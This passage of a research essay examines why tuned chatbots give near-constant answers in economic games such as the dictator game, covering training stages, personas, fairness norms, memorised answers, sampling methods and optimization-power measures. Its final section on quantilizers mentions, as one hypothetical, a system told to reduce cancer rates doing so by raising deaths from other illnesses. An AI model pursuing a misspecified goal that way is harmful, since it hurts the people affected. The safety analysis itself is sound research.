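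The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fortier and colleagues compared answers by meaning, so they counted the same idea in different words as alike, whereas Liu's main measure compares spelling and would count those answers as different. When Liu switched to a measure of meaning on the full set of 790 questions, the share of questions with a single cluster of answers rose from 40% to 79%. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore make a model repeat an idea, and preference tuning could make it repeat the wording as well. The idea matters more in the dictator game, because "$50" and "half each" are the same gift.

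Measurements of token probabilities suggest that both stages contribute. For the Zephyr models, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced the entropy of an answer's first token by 22% on factual questions, and that every later stage reduced it further. Averaging over all tokens, Liu found that entropy fell by 10% at supervised fine-tuning and a further 26% at DPO. In a story-writing test on another set of models, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of breadth. DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method then reduced breadth further, by similar amounts, while a repeated form of DPO preserved some of it. How much each stage contributes seems to depend on the developer's training recipe, so we can't assume that GPT-4 or any later commercial chatbot lost its variety at the same stage as Zephyr.

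#### Preferences that the base model already has

Fortier and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences that a base model already has. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples, plus 30 that showed how to format a metaphor. None of the 30 dealt with time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For every topic except hope, it favoured one image, such as a river for time, although no example had taught it to.

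Next, the researchers added a single metaphor on each topic to the training examples. Its image then appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors if it was the one the model already favoured, but in only 1–12% if it was the sixth most common. One example was never enough to make the model adopt a food image, such as time as a sandwich. For time, the researchers had to include the same implausible example five to seven times before the model used it.

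If gifts work like metaphors, a base model that leans towards $50 could give $50 almost every time after seeing a few examples of how to answer, even if none of them mentions fairness. A base model that already gives $50 70% of the time also needs less extra reward to reach that point than the ten-dictator model does. At β = 0.25, one extra unit of reward for giving $50 would raise that share to 99%.

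### Base and tuned models as predictors of people

If tuning removes human variety, base models might predict people's choices better. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) with 120 pairs of base and tuned models, each pair from the same developer. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games: bargaining over a sum of money, buying from a seller who may be lying, negotiating a price, and two repeated matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

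For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each available choice. They then calculated how well those probabilities correlated with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation in each pair won. Base models won 213 comparisons and tuned models won 22. The researchers left out about half of the 480 possible comparisons because a model put too little probability on valid choices or because both models predicted poorly. The result held under other cut-offs and when both models in a pair received identical text.

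The result reversed for games that people played only once. On 2,416 one-shot games with two players and two options each, tuned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Tuned models also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Within the longer games, they did better in the first round. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 to 32 in round one and lost 82 to 4 from round two onwards.

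Shapira and colleagues explain this by suggesting that raters approve of cooperative, fair and textbook behaviour, so tuning moves a model towards it. People play fairly close to the textbook in a simple one-shot game, but over several rounds they also bluff and retaliate. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for the base models. The dictator game is also one-shot, so the headline result of 213 to 22 is a poor guide to it.

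The study also doesn't measure how widely a model's own choices vary. Suppose people cooperate 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in three games. A model with cooperation probabilities of 97%, 98% and 99% would correlate perfectly with them, because its probabilities rise in step with theirs, yet it would almost always cooperate. A model with probabilities of 35%, 30% and 60% would vary its choices much more but have a lower correlation. Shapira and colleagues may be right to suggest that tuned models predict badly because tuning has cut off the rarer kinds of behaviour, but a correlation can't show that.

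### The same game at successive training stages

The direct test would measure the spread of one model's choices in the same game after each stage of training. No published study seems to do this. The closest is *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven families of open models, each with a base version, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after preference or reward training. Copies of each version played seven games against one another for 200 rounds.

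In five of the games, each player had the same choice, to cooperate or not, at several payoff levels. The table gives the average cooperation rate when the models could see the last 40 rounds.

| Game and cooperative action | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribute to the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource: take the smaller amount | 65% | 31% | 23% |
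| Donation: pay to benefit the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer: pay for a benefit that everyone shares | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and it made the models less cooperative. These models were reacting to one another over many rounds, unlike in the one-shot games, where chatbots often cooperate. In single decisions in the public goods game, preference or reward training raised contributions by an average of 9 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning alone.

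The main results are averages, and the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report describe differences among the seven families, not variation in each model's choices. When there are only two options, though, an average can limit how much choices vary. In the donation game, the final versions cooperated 10% of the time, so their choices had an average entropy of at most 0.46 bits, which is narrow. The base versions' rate of 54% allows an average entropy of up to 1 bit, but the actual figure could be much lower, because some base models might have nearly always donated while others nearly never did. In the volunteer game, the average moved from 76% to 40%, so choices could have varied more after tuning than before.

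Liu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8, so a study of spread would have to rerun the models without those settings.

#### A wide spread is not necessarily a human one

In the donation game, the base models' donation rate stayed between 53% and 54% as the benefit to others fell from 2.4 times the donor's cost to 1.1 times. A coin flip, which also ignores the payoffs, would produce similar figures. Yet choices like these could look very human when measured by entropy, since people on MobLab split almost evenly between cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

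A base model's gifts may also vary because it could be continuing a textbook, an exam question or a record of what people did. The worked example assumes that the ten-dictator model starts with the human proportions, but nobody has shown that a real base model has them. If a base model's gifts vary more than people's, some narrowing would bring their spread closer to that of people's gifts.

This can be tested directly on open models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Researchers could give every version the same dictator game in several wordings, sample a few hundred answers to each at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and compare the standard deviation, entropy and distance from human gifts. They would also need to count invalid replies, since base models often fail to name an amount. A sharp fall in spread at supervised fine-tuning would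 suggest that the training examples caused it, while a fall at DPO would suggest that raters' preferences did. If the base model already gave $50 nearly every time, researchers would first have to look for the cause in the text it learned from.

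## The assistant role, fairness norms and remembered answers

Tuning can make a chatbot far more likely to give one amount than any other, but it doesn't explain why that amount is $50 rather than $0 or $30. Three explanations for the amount are compatible with tuning and with one another.

A chatbot may play the same character, the helpful assistant, in every session. Running thirty sessions would then be more like asking one person thirty times than asking thirty people. If so, giving the chatbot a different character should change the amounts it chooses, and pooling answers from many characters should produce a spread closer to that of a group of people.

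The chatbot may instead name the amount that a dictator ought to give. An equal split is the obvious rule for dividing money between strangers. If so, we would expect it to give an amount other than half when another division is fairer, for example when the recipient is much poorer.

The chatbot may instead be repeating what its training text contained about a famous game. If so, its choices should change in a game that nobody has written about, even if the chatbot plays the same character and the game raises the same question of fairness.

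### One character, asked many times

Assigning a role can change a model's answers substantially. In an ultimatum game, Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted an offer of $1 when cast as a mathematician but demanded $50 when cast as a legislator. With no assigned role, its answers had clustered around the same two amounts, so the default prompt may sometimes lead GPT-4 to treat the game as a problem about payoffs and sometimes as one about fairness.

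The phrase "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't seem to cause the equal split. Einwiller and colleagues ran their dictator games with eight system prompts: an empty one, three very short ones, and four long ones used in the commercial products DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Most models centred on an equal split under all eight. The assistant role could still be the cause, because chat tuning may have trained it into the models deeply enough that it remains when the prompt is blank.

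DeepSeek's and Grok's long prompts made several models more generous, while Claude's had little effect. The paper inconsistently lists Llama 3 70B both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed. None of the eight prompts described a selfish person or any other particular character, so they can't show how much a persona would change the gifts.

Jackson and colleagues tested this more directly by giving GPT-4.1 profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". Changing the altruism score substantially changed the model's choices as dictator, banker and public goods player, but had little effect in the bomb risk game. The relationships between traits and choices were similar in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

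A persona can shift a chatbot's most common answer without making its answers more varied. By the law of total variance, answers pooled across personas can vary because each persona's own answers vary or because the personas' averages differ. With a single persona, only its own variation counts. If a mathematician always accepts $1 and a legislator always demands $50, neither has any variance, but an equal mixture of the two has a standard deviation of $24.50, more than the $20.3 among human responders on MobLab. A mix of personas can therefore match the human standard deviation even if each one always gives the same answer, as long as their answers differ enough.

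Demographic personas often don't differ enough. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and asked each persona 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the pooled answers with those of real respondents using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.46. It was 0.48 when the researchers copied the personas from the people who had answered each question, so the original personas' demographic mix wasn't the problem.

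A model that gives a typical answer for each demographic group leaves out the differences within the group. Suppose age, sex and income explained a tenth of the variance among the ten dictators, or 90 of the 900 units. A model that gave each group's average gift would then have a standard deviation of about $9.50, compared with the dictators' $30. If it instead gave each group's most common gift, and that was $50 in every group, the standard deviation would be zero. This may be why 40 personal profiles did so little to widen the spread of GPT-4o's reserve prices in Feng and colleagues' auctions, whereas profiles that state how altruistic or cautious a player is have a much larger effect.

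The single-character explanation has two weaknesses. The repeated dictator games in Granada suggest that even one person's gifts probably vary more than GPT-4's did. The default chatbot would also be an unusual person. Jackson and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's default choices with those of 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles. Only 30 of them, fewer than 2%, made choices that differed from the chatbot's by an average of no more than 10% of the answer range. A chatbot's combination of answers may be rare even if each answer is common in its own game.

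### An equal split as the right answer

A fairness norm is the simplest explanation for the $50 gift, but it has the least direct evidence. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may over-rely on fairness as a safe or normative answer. They also list training biases and a lack of self-interest as possible explanations, and their experiment can't distinguish among the three.

The wording of the replies gives some support to the idea that the models follow a fairness norm. DeepSeek V3 used more words such as "because" and "therefore" when it split the money equally than when it favoured one side. But the reason a model gives for a choice may not be why it made that choice, and the other models gave few reasons.

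Vitali and Banaji's results are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave half to a person who had judged a man and a woman alike, and nothing to a person who had favoured the man. A rule about what people deserve would explain both choices, whereas a habit of always giving half would explain only the first. But the prompt differed greatly from an ordinary dictator game, and the finding comes from one model.

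Some choices don't fit a norm of equal splitting. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the money. A norm of generosity could explain these gifts, but we would need another factor to explain when chatbots give only half.

Chatbots also choose half in games where an even split doesn't leave the players with equal amounts. An investor in the trust game who sends $50 keeps $50, while the banker receives $150. An investor who expected nothing back and wanted both players to have the same amount would send $25, leaving each with $75. The bomb risk game has no second player, yet several chatbots usually opened 50 boxes, which is also the choice with the highest expected score. A tendency to pick the middle of the range could explain many of these answers without any fairness norm.

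Giving the players unequal starting amounts would help distinguish a fair choice from a choice of the midpoint. Suppose the dictator starts with $80 and the recipient with $20, and the dictator may transfer anything from $0 to $80. Transferring $30 leaves each with $50, while the midpoint of the range is $40. Researchers could also vary the players' need or effort, then ask the model in separate sessions what a dictator should give, what most people would give and what it chooses to give. If the norm explanation is right, the model's choice should follow its answer about what a dictator should give, even when its answer about most people differs.

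### A remembered answer to a famous game

The dictator and ultimatum games appear in textbooks, exam answers and thousands of research papers, so a model could have seen them many times in training. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that this explains why models and people play differently. He divides a human choice into two parts:

human choice = textbook solution + δ,

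where δ is the gap that arises because people have limited time, attention and reasoning ability. A language model, on this account, retrieves the textbook solution from what it has read. It never has to work the problem out under human limits, so its δ in a familiar game is close to zero.

The argument fits games in which models play closer to theory than people do. In the beauty contest, for example, players choose numbers, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If that fraction is two-thirds, the textbook answer is zero, because each player should try to go lower than the others. Teo lists a study in which models behaved in a more sophisticated way than the original human participants.

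The idea that models retrieve the textbook solution fits the dictator game badly. That solution is for a self-interested dictator to give nothing, but Teo's table of earlier research shows that models give more than people do. The table also shows that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook solution is to defect. If models are retrieving answers in these games, they are retrieving something other than the solution in Teo's equation.

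Chatbots could instead be recalling the results of human experiments, but recall alone doesn't explain why a model would repeat only the equal split. A textbook that reports equal splits will usually also report that many people in the dictator role give nothing and that the average gift is below 30%.

GPT-4's forecasts of human gifts make this version of the explanation less likely. When Capraro and colleagues asked it to predict the gifts of 1,000 people, it estimated that, on average, 22.3% would give nothing and 15.7% would give exactly half. If GPT-4 simply repeated the gift that was most common in its average estimates, it would give nothing, but in Mei and colleagues' experiment it gave half every time. The forecasts did vary, though. In the one reply that Capraro and colleagues print, GPT-4 predicted that 350 of the 1,000 people would give half, more than for any other amount.

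Those forecasts don't seem to rely on remembered results from particular studies either. GPT-4's errors were not significantly different for studies published before and after 2021, which the researchers treated as the end of its training text. How often a study had been cited also didn't matter. GPT-4 could still have learned the general pattern of three peaks from the older literature.

#### Disguised and unfamiliar games

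Teo proposes rewording a game as one test of whether a model is retrieving a remembered answer. He argues that retrieved answers should be sensitive to a paraphrase, while human departures from theory should persist. By that standard, Einwiller and colleagues' results count against retrieval for DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, whose equal splits hardly changed with the wording, and leave it open for the erratic Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test is weak, however, because a model trained on hundreds of descriptions of a game could also recognize a new paraphrase.

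*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) shows that a familiar game is hard to disguise. The researchers changed how the positions and moves looked in tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, but kept the structure the same. Performance barely changed, and the models' reasoning frequently named the original game. A disguised dictator game would be at least as easy to recognize, since every version has one party split something with another.

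In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models on several games, changing the presentation and the payoffs. Showing the same information in a different form, such as a table instead of a sentence, changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when the two actions appeared in the opposite order, which shouldn't happen if the model is repeating a remembered answer to the prisoner's dilemma.

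The public goods results also suggest that the models weren't just recalling published findings. People typically start by contributing about half their money and contribute less as the rounds go on. Eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did at the end. If the models had been reproducing the published pattern, they should have reproduced the well-known decline too.

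One result does look like a remembered answer. When Bin Tareaf gave ultimatum responders 40 points for rejecting an offer, one of the twelve models began to reject low offers, but it used the cutoff people usually use in the ordinary game rather than 40.

Evidence from the 11–20 game, which is less famous, is mixed. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other earns 20 more. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and Lee (2024) found that, across many models, nearly all advanced methods failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with finding that models behave more like people in well-known games than in less familiar ones.

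If that difference is general, memory affects how models play, but it makes their choices more human in famous games. In that case, it can't be the main reason their choices vary less than people's in the dictator game, which is one of the most famous. Memory may still help determine which amount models give, with tuning or the assistant role removing the alternatives.

### Attempts to restore the human spread

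A change of prompt can make a model produce selfish dictators in the right numbers only if its training left it with information about them. GPT-4's forecasts in a study by Capraro and colleagues show that it had such information. The researchers gave it the instructions from 108 human experiments and asked how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. The table compares its forecasts for the standard dictator game with people's choices and with GPT-4's own choices as a player.

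| | Gave nothing | Gave half | Gave everything | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.7% | 25.9% | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4's forecast for 1,000 people | 22.3% | 15.7% | 21.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4 as dictator | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The forecast has the same three peaks as people's choices, but it predicts too many people who give everything and too few who give nothing. Its average is about $12 too high on a $100 stake, and its Wasserstein-1 distance from the human distribution would also be about $12 if it was too generous throughout the range. By that measure, a player who always gives $50 is at least $22 away, because 43% of people gave either nothing or everything.

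GPT-4 predicted people's choices less accurately in unusual versions of the game. In the all-or-nothing version described with the verb "boost", it predicted that 36.8% of people would act altruistically, but only 5% did. GPT-4 is an old model, but the comparison is useful because researchers tested the same product as both a player and a forecaster.

#### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, uses this ability to describe a range of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, and software then draws one from the list. To imitate the ten dictators, a model would have to write something like "$50: 0.4, $0: 0.3, $25: 0.2, $100: 0.1".

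Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many answers to compare verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities, with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% for verbalized sampling. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A model writing a list can avoid repeating earlier answers because they are in its context, which isn't the case across separate sessions.

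#### Mixtures of characters

In another approach, researchers keep the sessions separate but give the model a different character in each. They have the model play a game as every character, then choose how many of each to include so that the pooled answers match human data.

Closely matching people's choices in one game proves very little. A researcher could reproduce the ten dictators' choices exactly by instructing 30% of the characters to "always give $0", 20% to "always give $25", 40% to "always give $50" and 10% to "always give $100". All the information about human variety would then come from the researcher's choice of amounts and proportions.

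Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, fitted mixtures of characters on some games and tested them on others. They had GPT-4o play characters who reason to different depths about what an opponent will do, and chose the proportion of each character to match fewer than 200 human choices in the 11–20 game. They also tried characters with no obvious bearing on the game, including historical figures and personality types. Some of those mixtures matched people's choices in one version of the game but not in others.

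The mixture of reasoners did transfer to four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, where it reduced the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with unprompted GPT-4o. Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 games that varied the choices, bonuses and rules, and had 4,500 people play 1,500 of those games, chosen at random. In the average game, the mixture gave 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people took as unprompted GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.38 compared with the standard game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 compared with an established model of limited human reasoning.

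Almost none of those games could have been in GPT-4o's training text, so the mixture wasn't reproducing published results for them. GPT-4o could apply different ways of thinking to a new problem when prompted to. That fits the single-character explanation better than the recall explanation, although these games involved strategy rather than dividing money with a stranger.

Jackson and colleagues' trait profiles cover the dictator game. They fitted a separate mixture of profiles for each of ten game roles and measured the Wasserstein-1 distance from the MobLab players. Varying risk aversion alone brought GPT-4.1 much closer to people in every role. Adding strategic sophistication and trust improved the match further, and in most roles the resulting distribution largely overlapped with the human one. Fairness gave the closest match of any single trait for dictators.

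As a control, the researchers replaced the economic traits with irrelevant ones, such as a preference for the colour orange and the amount of milk in one's coffee, and tried to match individual players across games. Even one irrelevant trait improved the match substantially over the default prompt, because changing its level changed GPT-4.1's choices somewhat and gave the fitting procedure more answers to choose from. Adding more irrelevant traits improved the match little, while adding economic traits kept improving it up to about three. Some of the improvement from any set of characters therefore comes from having more than one answer available.

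The profiles also helped predict people's choices. The researchers found the profile that best matched a player's choices in other games and used it to predict their choice in a held-out game. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the held-out game, compared with 1.43 times when a randomly drawn person's choice was used as the prediction. The 1.11 figure is slightly optimistic because it uses the number of traits that worked best for each game.

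Both studies took the proportions of characters from human data, so they didn't test whether the models could estimate those proportions. A model that can play a selfish dictator on request may still be unable to estimate how common selfish dictators are.

### When a model can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ability to sample from a distribution with its ability to describe one. When they told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, it answered A in all 200 sessions. When they swapped the probabilities, its answer switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance was 0.52 for plain sampling and 0.03 for describing.

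That contrast is limited evidence, because the prompt contained the percentages and the model only had to repeat them. The survey questions are a better test because the prompt didn't supply the answer. Asking once for the whole population's answers gave a distance of 0.22 from real respondents, compared with 0.46 for 100 personas. GPT-4o was no better at sampling answers to the questions it described well, and the correlation between the two errors was 0.008. If ignorance of the population caused the narrow answers, the two errors should have been correlated.

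A model's narrow range of choices in a game therefore doesn't show that it lacks information about how people differ or that it is malfunctioning. An economist may know that a third of people give nothing in the dictator game and still give half every time, because what she chooses is a separate question from what other people choose. The ordinary dictator game prompt is only about the model's own choice.

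Jang and colleagues' result is harder to excuse, because their prompts asked for a random draw. It may be partly because the best single guess is always the most common answer. Suppose one of the ten dictators is picked at random and a model has to guess the gift. If it always says $50, it is right 40% of the time. If it varies its guesses in the group's true proportions, it is right only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Training that rewards each correct answer would therefore favour the constant guess, even in a model that could describe all four amounts. Jang and colleagues found that base models from three families came closer to the requested distributions than their tuned versions did, which fits this account.

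To test whether the assistant role or a failure to sample explains the narrowness, researchers could tell a model in each new session that it is a person drawn at random from the MobLab players, and ask for that person's gift. If the gifts then spread out like people's, the default role caused most of the narrowness. If they still bunch on one amount, even though the model correctly describes the spread of the players' gifts, changing the role isn't enough. The survey personas suggest the second outcome, because 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repeated sessions.

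Rewording or rearranging the prompt can restore some of the missing variety. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the survey options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which cut the distance from real respondents' answers from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no effect. Almost any added randomness would bring such narrow answers closer to people's, but in two open models the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution that the model itself described. They ended up closer to that distribution than to equal probabilities for every option.

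Changing the training is a more thorough fix. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied a small Qwen model that could usually state a requested distribution correctly but sampled from it badly. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best change of prompt or sampling settings removed only 19% of the model's error.

They then trained the model on groups of answers to the same prompt. Each answer earned

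2 × (its target share − its share among the other answers in the group).

If the target is the ten dictators' answers and every other answer in the group is $50, another $50 gets a reward of 2 × (0.4 − 1), or −1.2, while a gift of nothing gets 2 × (0.3 − 0), or 0.6. Answers that are rarer than in the target therefore gain probability until their shares match it. After this training, the model's probability of heads fell to 4.1%, and it also sampled better from kinds of distribution it had not trained on. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can also bring a model's variety closer to a target, whether the model starts with too little or too much.

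Both kinds of training need a target. A chatbot trained to match its own description of people would reproduce the mistakes in that description. If the target were GPT-4's average forecast, the chatbot would give away the entire $100 in about 22% of sessions, more than twice as often as people do.

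## Whether a narrow set of choices shows strong optimization

A player optimizes when it chooses what serves some goal well, and it optimizes strongly when few of the available choices would serve that goal better. A simple argument for inferring strong optimization from narrow choices is that a strong optimizer works out the best option and picks it every time. People's choices vary because people make mistakes and want several things at once. A chatbot's choices hardly vary, so it apparently has one goal and optimizes strongly for it.

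A narrow set of choices is not persuasive evidence of strong optimization, because some players that optimize weakly or not at all never vary their choices, and some perfect optimizers vary theirs a great deal.

### Constant players and varied optimizers

A program that always prints "50" has no goal, even though its output never varies. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the same point about a coin that always comes up heads. We don't need to suppose that the coin wants to land that way, because "it always comes up heads" already predicts every flip.

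A satisficer, a player that takes the first acceptable option, can also make the same choice every time. Suppose two dictators each accept any split of $100 that leaves both players at least $40. The one who considers the equal split first always gives $50, while the one who considers amounts in random order gives anything from $40 to $60. Neither is looking for the best option, even though the first dictator's choices vary less.

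A maximizer's choices may vary if several options are equally good. In the dictator game, the two payoffs always add up to $100, so a player who wants the largest total has no reason to prefer one gift over another. It could give a different amount in every session and still be maximizing perfectly. If it always gives the same amount, we learn only how it breaks ties. In Foster's experiments, Gemma always picked whichever of two equally good actions was listed first.

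In some games the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If a player shows heads with probability *p*, an opponent who knows *p* can win a share of rounds equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The best *p* is one half, which gives the highest entropy for two options. A player who always shows heads has zero entropy and loses every round once the opponent notices. In Foster's outguessing game, some models worked out the right mix but then played one action every time. Their choices were narrow because they failed to optimize.

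None of the six games in the chatbot studies requires this kind of randomness, and most have a single best choice for a selfish player. Even so, the spread among people doesn't show that they optimize weakly. A crowd of perfect maximizers with different goals would also spread out. Mei and colleagues describe a family of goals that shows how. A player's utility is

*U* = [*b* × √(own payoff) + (1 − *b*) × √(partner's payoff)]²,

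where *b* is the weight on the player's own payoff. The square roots mean that a dollar matters more to a player who has little, so the player cares how the money is divided as well as how much there is. The best gift leaves the two payoffs in the ratio *b*² to (1 − *b*)². A dictator with a weight of 1 gives nothing, one with a weight of 0.634 gives $25, one with a weight of 0.5 gives $50, and one with a weight of 0 gives everything.

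All ten dictators in the invented group could therefore be perfect maximizers, even though their gifts have a standard deviation of $30. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, stable preferences could explain nearly every student's choices, which suggests that real dictators are sometimes maximizers too, at least within one sitting. If they are, a chatbot's choices vary less than a crowd's because the chatbot has a single set of preferences while people's preferences differ, and the chatbot may be no better than they are at choosing what best fits its own preferences.

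### Measuring optimization in bits

To compare how strongly players optimize, we need a measure that looks at how good their choices are. Yudkowsky proposes one. Take the possible outcomes, count those that are at least as good as the one the player achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller that share, the harder the outcome was to reach by chance. Applied to a choice in a game, the measure is

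optimization strength = −log₂ (share of the reference distribution that does at least as well by the stated goal).

The reference distribution is the set of choices we rank a given choice against. A choice scores about 20 bits if only one in a million random choices would do as well, and zero if every other choice does at least as well.

The table applies the measure to the ten dictators, of whom three give nothing, two give $25, four give $50 and one gives everything.

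| Gift | Goal: own money | Goal: equality | Goal: recipient's money | Goal: joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.74 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0 |
| $50 | 0.15 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 0 |

If the goal is to maximize one's own money, nine of the ten dictators do at least as well as someone who gives $50, so a $50 gift scores −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If the goal is equality, only the four who give $50 do as well, so the same gift scores 1.32 bits. If the goal is to maximize the joint payoff, it scores zero, because every gift leaves the same total.

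The calculation doesn't use the spread of a player's choices. A model that always gives $0, one that always gives $50 and one that always gives $100 are equally narrow, but they score 1.74, 0.15 and 0 bits when the goal is to keep the most money. A dictator drawn at random from the group averages 0.78 bits for that goal, so the model that always gives $50 scores lower than the group's average member, even though its choices vary less than the group's.

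#### Why the dictator game can't show strong optimization

The highest score in the table, 3.32 bits, is the most any choice can score against ten people. Real samples are larger, but popular choices still score low. Against the people in the studies that Capraro and colleagues pooled, a dictator who keeps all the money scores 1.5 bits and one who splits it equally scores 1.9. A superhuman optimizer that made either choice would get the same score as a person who made it in two seconds.

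In this game, anyone can easily find the gift that maximizes their own money or makes the payoffs equal, so choosing the best gift every time is little evidence of how strongly a player could optimize. Strong optimization by this measure is possible only in a task where good choices are rare.

#### The choice of reference distribution

A blog post titled *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the definition isn't fully rigorous because it doesn't specify what a "random try" is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the assumption explicit by adding a default distribution, which describes what we'd expect if the player did nothing or took some default action. But a dictator has no obvious default, and the score depends heavily on which one we pick. The next table shows the score for a $50 gift when the goal is equality.

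| Reference distribution | Share that gives exactly $50 | Score for giving $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 whole-dollar gifts, equally likely | 1.0% | 6.7 bits |
| People in the studies that Capraro and colleagues pooled | 25.9% | 1.9 bits |
| The ten dictators | 40% | 1.3 bits |
| A base model that already gives $50 in 70% of sessions | 70% | 0.5 bits |

Each reference distribution measures something different. Equal probabilities show how small a share of the options meets the goal, human choices show whether the model does better than people, and the base model's choices show how much optimization tuning added. A human reference seems the most useful for comparing chatbots with people, but calling a model "strongly optimizing" means little without specifying both the goal and the reference.

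#### Too few bits can count against an optimizer

Yudkowsky treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence that something is optimizing. A reader of the essay pointed out that his measure counts every outcome at least as good as the one we saw, but the evidence depends on how likely optimizers and non-optimizers are to produce that particular outcome. If we know that any optimizer present would reach at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce something as good only once in 1,024 tries.

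The same reasoning applies to the trust game, where the joint payoff is $100 plus twice the investment. At least half of the human investors on MobLab sent $30 or less, so sending $50 scores at least one bit for the goal of maximizing the joint payoff. But a chatbot that sends $50 every time is probably not a strong optimizer for that goal, because a strong optimizer would invest all $100.

### Quantilizers, which limit optimization by design

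Researchers have also studied how to build systems that optimize only to a chosen degree. Jessica Taylor, who was a research fellow at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might perform, ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal.

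A quantilizer is meant to avoid the extreme actions that a badly specified goal can favour. For example, a system told to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing deaths from other illnesses. A quantilizer is unlikely to do that, because people hardly ever do.

Suppose a quantilizer samples from the top half of the ten dictators, ranked by how much money they keep. The top half consists of the three who give nothing and the two who give $25, so the quantilizer gives $0 in 60% of sessions and $25 in 40%. Its gifts have a standard deviation of about $12 and average 1.44 bits of optimization for keeping money. The model that always gives $50 scores 0.15 bits, so here the quantilizer is the stronger optimizer even though its choices vary more.

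A quantilizer can also make the same choice every time. If it samples from the top 30% by own money, it always gives $0. If it samples from the top 40% by equality, it always gives $50, just as a perfect maximizer of equality would. If the reference distribution instead gave each of the 101 whole-dollar gifts the same probability, the maximizer would still give $50, but the quantilizer would give anything from about $30 to $70. When many people already choose the best option in a game, constant answers don't show whether a system was designed to optimize weakly or optimizes as hard as it can.

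The limit on optimization has a precise form. If *q* is the top share from which a quantilizer samples, it never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the reference distribution does. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the reference distribution.

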